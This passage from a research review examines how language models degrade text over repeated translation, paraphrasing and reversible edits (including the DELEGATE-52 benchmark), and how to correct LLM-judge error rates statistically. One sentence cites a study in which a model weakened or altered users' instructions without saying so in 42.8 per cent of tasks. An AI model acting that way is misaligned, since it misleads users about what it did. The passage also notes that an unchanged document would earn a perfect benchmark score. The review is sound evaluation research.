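These figures can't be plain averages over 100 passes, because a score that started at 1 and lost 0.038 per pass would reach zero after about 26 passes. They are more useful for ranking the languages than for estimating how much the score falls over a chain.

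Mohamed and colleagues attribute the ranking partly to script, since French, German and Dutch share the Latin alphabet with English, and partly to the models having seen less text in some languages during training. The second explanation fits these results better, because Vietnamese also uses the Latin alphabet but did slightly worse than Chinese with Mistral.

Scores fell nearly to zero in chains that mixed languages and models. With French and Thai in every pass and two models taking turns at random, the score was 0.063 after ten passes and 0.04 after 100. With four languages in every pass, it was 0.054 after ten passes and 0.04 after 100. Both chains levelled off only because their scores could hardly fall further, so a flat curve is reassuring only when the score is high.

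The researchers conclude that adding languages speeds up the damage, but the scores don't show that each translation did more harm in the longer chain. A pass through four languages involves five translations and a pass through two involves three, so ten passes meant 50 translations in one chain and 30 in the other. Mixing models didn't always increase the damage either. When text was translated through Thai, a mixture of Llama and Mistral lost facts slightly more slowly than Mistral alone, and adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, slowed the loss in the chain with two languages.

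Factuality also declined when the models rephrased 30 of the news articles in English instead of translating them, and it was still falling after 100 rephrasings.

### Temperature and prompts

The same researchers varied the temperature for Llama on 30 articles translated through French. At a temperature near zero, the score dropped slightly in the first two passes and then levelled off. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and was still falling after 100 passes. Instructions not to add, omit or change any detail also preserved more than a simple request to translate.

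Low temperature can stop drift because at temperature 0 the same input always gives the same output. Once a round trip through French returns a text unchanged, every later pass will too. At a higher temperature, each pass can pick different words, and the next pass starts from the result.

This may explain the apparent conflict with Belem and colleagues' single-pass finding that certainty distortion was higher at a temperature of 0. That setting can make the first rewrite more biased and still prevent further changes in later ones. A chain might lose a hedge on the first pass and then repeat the overconfident version unchanged for the next 99. Nobody has tested both effects in the same chain.

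### Paraphrasing the same finding five times

Belem and colleagues also had each of their five models paraphrase a sentence and then its own output, for up to five passes. The judge compared every version with the original sentence. In the scientific findings, most changes in certainty occurred on the first pass, and the rates then levelled off. In the X-ray reports, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original kept rising, from 20 per cent after one pass to 40 per cent after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat, below 15 per cent for every model except Llama 3.3.

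If each pass had made a further 20 per cent of the unaffected sentences more certain, the total after five would have been

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 per cent

The actual growth was slower, perhaps because some sentences had no hedge to remove. The X-ray sentences had 4.84 expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so the models had more hedges to remove one at a time. The researchers suggest that this may explain the difference between the two fields. Only the scientific prompt included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which may also have forced most of the changes into the first pass.

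The share of sentences that became more certain can stay level while the sentences keep changing. A sentence that goes from "may" to "probably" on the first pass and to "certainly" on the third counts as more certain than the original both times. Some sentences could also return to their original certainty while others move away from it. Measuring how much each sentence changes on each pass would show whether the science text had stopped changing.

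It's also unclear whether people would do better, because the paper has no human baseline. Earlier studies it cites found that repeated human retelling preserves some features of a text and alters others, but none measured certainty in a chain of people doing the same rewriting task.

### Edits that should cancel out

Long chains of edits are harder to score than chains of paraphrases, because each edit is supposed to change the document. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from April 2026, solves this by using edits that can be undone. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave models an instruction and then its reverse. In one case, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so nobody has to write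 a reference answer.

The benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes, subtitles, music notation and Python code. Its 310 test cases each have a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten reversible edits and some related files that the model doesn't need. A test run has ten round trips, or 20 steps, and repeats some edits if there are fewer than ten. The reconstruction score after k steps is

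RS@k = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

Each field has its own program for measuring similarity. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40, 40 and 20 per cent of the score. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g does. General-purpose measures did much worse. Among documents of about the right length, the best of them, GPT-5.4 as a judge, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the field-specific scores. Judges and embeddings tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

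These are the results for six of the 19 models. The constant-rate column shows what the score would be if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 | 49.7% |
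| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39.4 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41.1 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | below 0.1 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost an average of 25 points after 20 steps. The paper describes this as corrupting 25 per cent of the content, but the figure depends on how the score weights each part of the content. For example, a recipe that lost all its tips would lose 20 points, even though it would still produce the same dish.

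The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, such as wrong quantities, which are harder to notice than a missing page. The models did best on Python, where 17 of the 19 scored at least 98 after 20 steps. They generally did worse on ordinary prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 in only 11 of the 52 fields.

### Why the loss slows down

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3 per cent after the first round trip. At a constant rate, it would have kept

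0.943¹⁰ = 55.6 per cent

after ten, but it actually kept 71.5. All the other models in the table also did better than a constant rate predicts.

Differences between documents can explain much of this. Suppose half the documents suffer no damage and the other half lose 11.4 per cent of what remains on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3 per cent, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the damaged half are down to 30 per cent and the average is 65 per cent, even though each document's rate of loss never changed.

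Damage is concentrated in some runs. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80 per cent of the total loss to single round trips that cost a document at least 10 points. For GPT-5.4, 13.9 per cent of runs had such a drop in the first round trip. If the risk were the same for every document in every round trip, 78 per cent would have had at least one by the end, but only 55 per cent did. Many documents come through almost intact while others suffer large losses, so an average score of 71.5 doesn't mean that a typical document loses a little over a quarter of its content. A user who checks only a few edits could easily miss the one that does the damage.

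Repetition probably contributes too. Once an edit has destroyed the dates in a document, repeating it can't destroy them again, and the researchers found that repeating one edit throughout a run did less damage than rotating several.

The loss continues over longer runs, but more slowly. In runs of 100 steps, GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 steps to 58.7 at the end. Its score was also lower for longer documents. After 20 steps, it was 91.4 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 for those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score by only 0.4 points after two steps but by 6.3 after 20, so a short test would have made the files look almost harmless.

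### What a round trip can hide

A model that ignored both instructions and returned the document unchanged would score 100. To measure how often models avoided the edits, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 steps. It classified 93.8 per cent as full or partial attempts at the edit, but 16.7 per cent were only partial. Partial edits are usually easier to reverse, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

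Two errors can also cancel. If a model converts accounts into euros at the wrong exchange rate and later converts them back at the same rate, it recovers the original figures, even though the euro amounts were wrong. The paper considers this unlikely because it assumes models make errors at random. That is reasonable for slips, but a model that has the wrong exchange rate may well use it in both directions.

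The reverse edit can make a model look worse than it would in ordinary use. People seldom ask for an edit and then ask to undo it, and a low score doesn't show whether the original edit or its reversal caused the damage. If the model split the accounts correctly but failed to merge them again, someone who wanted only the split would have had a good result.

DELEGATE-52 requires reversible edits, which also excludes the edits that matter most for tone and framing. "Make this letter friendlier" has no exact opposite, so the test can't measure what happens to a writer's voice or argument over 20 revisions. The score, like the share of texts changed, also can't reveal a systematic lean, because it falls whether the errors favour someone or occur at random.

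### Better tools and newer models

In the main test, models had to write out the whole document again at every step, which gave them a chance to change parts they should have left alone. The researchers also tested four GPT models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. After 20 steps, the models scored about 6 points lower on average with the tools than without them, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 instead of 71.5.

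The programmer Simon Willison objected to this comparison in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate* because the file tools could only read and write whole files, so a model using them still had to copy out the document. Better editing tools make targeted changes. Willison (2026), in *datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0*, describes one for Claude that replaces an exact piece of text and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. It makes no change if that text occurs more than once.

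The objection is strong for small corrections but weaker for many of the benchmark's tasks. Splitting accounts into categories, for example, affects every entry, so replacing one phrase at a time would be slow. The models could also run code, so they could have avoided recopying by writing a program. GPT-5.4 did so for 45 per cent of its edits and GPT-4.1 for 10 per cent. The experiment shows that basic tools don't solve the problem, but it doesn't show how well a good editing system would do.

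Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) largely accepts this. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification and specialised tools. It doesn't report how much those measures help. A test on the same documents, with a targeted editor and an automatic comparison after each step, would measure the reduction.

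All 19 models are now dated, and the scores were rising quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7 after 20 steps, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Current models may well do better, though newer models aren't necessarily more faithful to a request. In a single-pass test of business writing, AlShikh (2026) found in *I Know Better Than You* that Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the user's instructions without saying so in 42.8 per cent of 145 tasks.

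## How far the measuring instruments can be trusted

Laban and colleagues could score a recipe with a program that checks its ingredients, but no such program exists for framing, omission or political balance. Most studies of those distortions use a language model as the judge, so the judge's mistakes end up in the results. Collecting more texts doesn't correct these mistakes, because a judge that wrongly flags one in ten faithful summaries will do so at the same rate in a larger sample.

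### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge's sensitivity is the share of distorted texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of faithful texts that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true rate of distortion, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part of the sum is the distortions that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Solving for p gives

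p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 89 per cent flags 200 of 1,000 summaries. The true rate is then

(0.20 + 0.89 − 1)/(0.86 + 0.89 − 1) = 0.09/0.75 = 12 per cent

About 103 of the 200 summaries the judge flags are distorted, and the other 97 are false alarms. The judge classifies 89 per cent of all summaries correctly, but it overstates the rate of distortion by two-thirds.

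*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. The allowance for false alarms from Belem and colleagues' certainty judge is the same correction with sensitivity set to 100 per cent.

An imperfect judge overstates the rate of rare distortions and understates the rate of common ones. The judge in the example would report 11 per cent for a model that never distorted anything and 71 per cent for one that distorted 80 per cent of texts. Its false alarms and missed distortions cancel out at a true rate of 44 per cent. Any difference it measures between models is 75 per cent of the real difference.

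The corrected rate has its own uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from texts that people have labelled. Let r be the observed rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity and n the number of texts judged. If people have labelled m_d distorted and m_f faithful texts, the squared standard error is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m_f + p² s(1 − s)/m_d] / (s + c − 1)²

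With 100 labelled texts of each kind, the 95 per cent interval around the 12 per cent estimate runs from about 4 to 20 per cent. Judging a million summaries instead of 1,000 would narrow it only to about 5 to 19 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the summaries are faithful. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling, people would label about three and a half times as many faithful texts as distorted ones.

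Using human labels alone can be better than using a judge. If people labelled 200 summaries chosen at random and found 12 per cent distorted, the interval would be about 7.5 to 16.5 per cent, which is narrower than the corrected judge's. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected labels to give a better estimate than the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

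A judge's error rate also depends on how researchers count replies that their software can't read. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports an error rate of 4.72 per cent for individual checklist items. Counting every unreadable reply as an error raises it to 18.3 per cent.

### Using one calibration for several models

Another way to correct a judge is to record how often its "distorted" labels are right on one set of texts and apply that share elsewhere, as Pastorino and Moosavi did with their framing jury. The share changes with the true rate of distortion, which can differ between models as well as between topics. Here is the same invented judge with 1,000 summaries by each of two models:

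| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of distortion | 12% | 40% |
| Distorted summaries flagged | 103 | 344 |
| Faithful summaries flagged | 97 | 66 |
| Flagged summaries that are distorted | 52% | 84% |
| Unflagged summaries that are distorted | 2% | 9% |

Applying model A's shares to model B's 410 flagged and 590 unflagged summaries gives an estimated rate of 22 per cent, little more than half the true rate of 40 per cent. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity gives the correct rate.

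That formula still assumes that the judge is equally good at assessing both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can fail when this isn't true. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' labels put it well behind:

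| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −6.6 points |

The 95 per cent intervals for the first two rows exclude zero, so these estimates look like firm evidence for the wrong conclusion. Using separate error rates avoids this false confidence, but the interval for Mistral Large then runs from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

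The correction made things worse because of its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Gemma's answers it was 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch between the assumed error rates and the real ones.

Fiedler recommends checking the judge against human labels for each model before using shared error rates, but this requires much of the labelling that shared rates would avoid. The check isn't always enough, either. On mathematics questions, the two models had almost identical true accuracy and the judges' error rates didn't differ detectably between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

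### What ordinary confidence intervals leave out

Most published confidence intervals allow for chance in which texts the researchers happened to sample. They don't allow for the possibility that another judge, or another wording of the instructions, would have given a different result. In simplified form, with N texts, M judges and V versions of the prompt,

variance of the result = σ²_texts/N + σ²_judges/M + σ²_prompts/V

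Each σ² is the variance from one source. A study with a single judge has M = 1, so adding more texts doesn't change the size of the second term.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated a fuller version of this formula for several tasks. One task used 141 replies from the safety benchmark AILuminate, rated by three judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the result. Disagreements between judges about particular replies added 16.7 per cent, and differences in how judges responded to the prompt's wording added 12.4 per cent. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent, and the contribution of temperature was also negligible.

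In this task and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so correct confidence intervals would be about two to three times as wide.

More data can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing drew samples from 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, calculated ordinary 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt, and checked whether they contained the average over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 matches, only 78 per cent of the intervals did, because they had narrowed around that one judge's answer. The test measured whether one set-up represented the others, not whether any of them matched human opinion.

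Averaging over several judges is a fairly cheap remedy. For the safety benchmark, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49 per cent, at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Running every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times would cut it by only another 5 per cent, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one prompt. On Chatbot Arena, averaging raised agreement with human votes from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent when judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but from 68.3 to 69.6 per cent when they compared two answers directly.

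Prompt wording doesn't always have a small effect. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, four prompts produced similar accuracy and accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance. A fifth prompt, which Messing had excluded, did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many replies were cut off as a result. Including it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the share to 70 per cent. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of how AI agents use software tools, found that the prompt's format moved one judge's scores by more than 5 points, while temperature moved scores by at most 0.6. The effect of the format changed with a different judge and model.

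Researchers sometimes rerun the judge with the same prompt and report that the results hardly change. As *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* points out, these reruns measure only the randomness in the judge's output. Testing how the prompt's wording affects the results requires several paraphrases of the instructions, and three are too few for a precise estimate.

### Choices that reverse a conclusion

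Judge error matters most when researchers use the labels to test a hypothesis, such as whether Conservative manifestos are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets with 18 models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared each conclusion with the one drawn from human labels.

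Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of hypotheses, and small models did so for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent, with some set-ups, for classifying ideology and frames.

Those figures describe researchers who choose a reasonable set-up in good faith. Baumann and colleagues also asked what someone could achieve by trying every set-up and reporting the most convenient:

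| Desired false conclusion | Hypotheses for which at least one set-up produced it |
|---|---|
| A significant effect where none exists | 94.4% |
| No significant effect where one exists | 98.1% |
| A significant effect in the wrong direction | 68.3% |

Trying many set-ups, like rewording a question repeatedly, makes even unlikely errors easy to find. Prompt wording can therefore matter to a dishonest researcher even though it explained less than 1 per cent of the overall variation in risk.

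The 31 per cent partly reflects how the study defines a wrong conclusion. An effect counts as real if the human labels give a p-value below 0.05, so when the p-value is near that threshold, a tiny change in the labels can turn a real effect into a missed one. Error rates for such hypotheses approached 70 per cent. A second group of human annotators would probably have reversed some of those conclusions too. The study also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

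Newer models can also disagree with one another. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* had three frontier models rate the same work tasks for how exposed they are to AI, using the same instructions. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. An estimate of AI's effect on the labour market across American counties was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and not significant with another's.

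### Adding a small human sample

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, propose a remedy from econometrics. Researchers first decide how they would label the texts if time and money were unlimited, usually by having an expert read each one. A model then labels every text, and the researchers apply the expensive procedure to a small sample and use those labels to correct the model's errors. Without such a sample, the choice of model or prompt changed the size, sign and statistical significance of the paper's results in finance and political economy.

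For a simple rate, one version of this method is

corrected rate = h + λ(R − r)

Here h is the share of the sample that people label as distorted, r is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and R is the share of all the texts that it flags. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the people's. If people find distortion in 13 per cent of a random sample, the judge flags 22 per cent of it and 20 per cent of all the texts, and λ is 0.5, the corrected rate is

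13 + 0.5 × (20 − 22) = 12 per cent

By chance, the sample contained slightly too many texts of the kind that the judge flags, and the formula adjusts for this. With the judge from the earlier example and 200 human labels, this adjustment would narrow the margin of error from about 4.5 to 3.6 points, which is what about 320 human labels would give without the judge. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human labels.

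The same idea works for comparisons. Suppose a judge flags 24 per cent of summaries of left-leaning articles and 16 per cent of summaries of right-leaning ones, a gap of 8 points. If the human sample shows that the judge overstates distortion by 12 points in the first group and 5 in the second, the real gap is only 1 point.

Lee and colleagues show that corrections of this kind give wrong results if the hand-labelled texts have a different true rate from the rest. Drawing the hand-labelled sample at random from the texts under study avoids this, but each new model then needs a new sample. Even with a random sample, a poor judge can cause errors. In Fiedler's biology test, a version of this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

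Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the human sample alone. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that the corrections they tested brought false positives down to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. These findings are compatible, because a corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human sample and still be too uncertain to detect a small effect.

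### When the summaries are the data

Some researchers have a model summarise long documents and then analyse the summaries. LeCompte's *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* describes a paper on the errors this causes, *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error* (revised July 2026), by the finance researchers Grieser, Cookson, Fathollahi and Venugopal. They had GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini, Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B summarise the risk sections of annual reports and earnings-call transcripts from S&P 500 companies, covering 2005 to 2024. They examined omission, where a summary loses information, and injection, where it gains information from outside the source.

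Both errors can enter an estimate in the same way as a judge's mistakes. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many companies warn of cyberattacks. If x is the true share, o the omission rate and j the injection rate, then

share of summaries with the warning = (1 − o)x + j(1 − x)

So 1 − o corresponds to sensitivity and 1 − j to specificity. If both rates are the same for all companies, differences between groups of companies shrink in the summaries. If the rates vary, the summaries can show a difference that isn't in the reports. Suppose 60 per cent of small companies and 60 per cent of large ones give the warning, but large companies write longer reports. If the model omits the warning from 10 per cent of the summaries of short reports and 40 per cent of those of long ones, and never injects it, the warning will appear in 54 per cent of the small companies' summaries and 36 per cent of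 the large companies', a gap of 18 points where the reports have none.

Such unequal omission is plausible, since Bedi and colleagues found that medical summaries left out a much larger share of important sentences when they were far shorter than their sources. A human sample can correct for it only if people read the original reports, because experts who checked labels only against the summaries could agree with every label without noticing a missing warning.

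### Agreement for the wrong reason

A reliable instrument gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to measure. Messing's method covers only reliability. If three judges all rate text as neutral because its style is formal, their ratings will agree closely, and the average will be precise but wrong.

Researchers usually test validity by comparing the judge with people, but people make mistakes too. If annotators catch 90 per cent of distortions and wrongly mark 5 per cent of faithful texts, their labels will put a true rate of 12 per cent at about 15, and a correction based on those labels will move the judge's estimate towards 15 as well. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes treating human and model labels as two noisy measurements and adding a second, independent rater to estimate the errors in both. This takes more labelling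 when people are less consistent, as with expressed certainty, where Belem and colleagues' annotators agreed only weakly.

Even good agreement with accurate annotators doesn't show what a judge is responding to. If people find a serious omission in 80 of 100 short summaries and 20 of 100 long ones, a program that only counts words and flags every short summary would match their labels on 160 of the 200. That gives a kappa of 0.6, about the same as the framing jury's agreement with experts in *Frame In, Frame Out*. The program's labels would also be perfectly repeatable.

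The program would fail as soon as a model learned to write short summaries that kept everything important, because it would flag them all. Its sensitivity and specificity on the original texts were both 80 per cent, so the corrected rate would be

(1 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 133 per cent

An impossible result at least shows that something is wrong, but a judge that responded partly to length and partly to omissions would produce a believable number. Lee and colleagues name length and style as possible influences on judges, and either could make a judge's error rates differ between models.

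One way to test an instrument is to change the cue it is suspected of relying on while keeping the property it is meant to measure the same. Padding a short summary with empty phrases shouldn't change whether it omits something, so a judge that changes its verdict is responding to length. The paraphrase control for COVERAGE-TRACE changed the wording instead, and much of the method's apparent ability to detect omissions disappeared.

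Another approach is to break the concept into components and have the judge test each one separately. For an omission, the judge would have to answer three questions:

| Component | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Is the fact in the source? | A quotation from the source |
| Does the reader need it for the stated purpose? | The part of the purpose that it serves |
| Does the summary convey it in any wording? | The closest passage in the summary |

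A fixed rule then records an omission if the answers are yes, yes and no. Someone who disagrees with the verdict can see whether the judge invented the fact, overrated its importance or overlooked a paraphrase. A single label wouldn't show this, even with a high kappa, and the word-counting program couldn't supply the quotations.

The components need checking against human labels too, because a judge may use length as a cue for importance or quote a passage that doesn't support its answer. Errors in the components also add up, as errors do across the claims in a long answer. The rule also has to fit the concept. This is easier for an omitted blood thinner than for framing, because researchers disagree on whether tone should count as framing.
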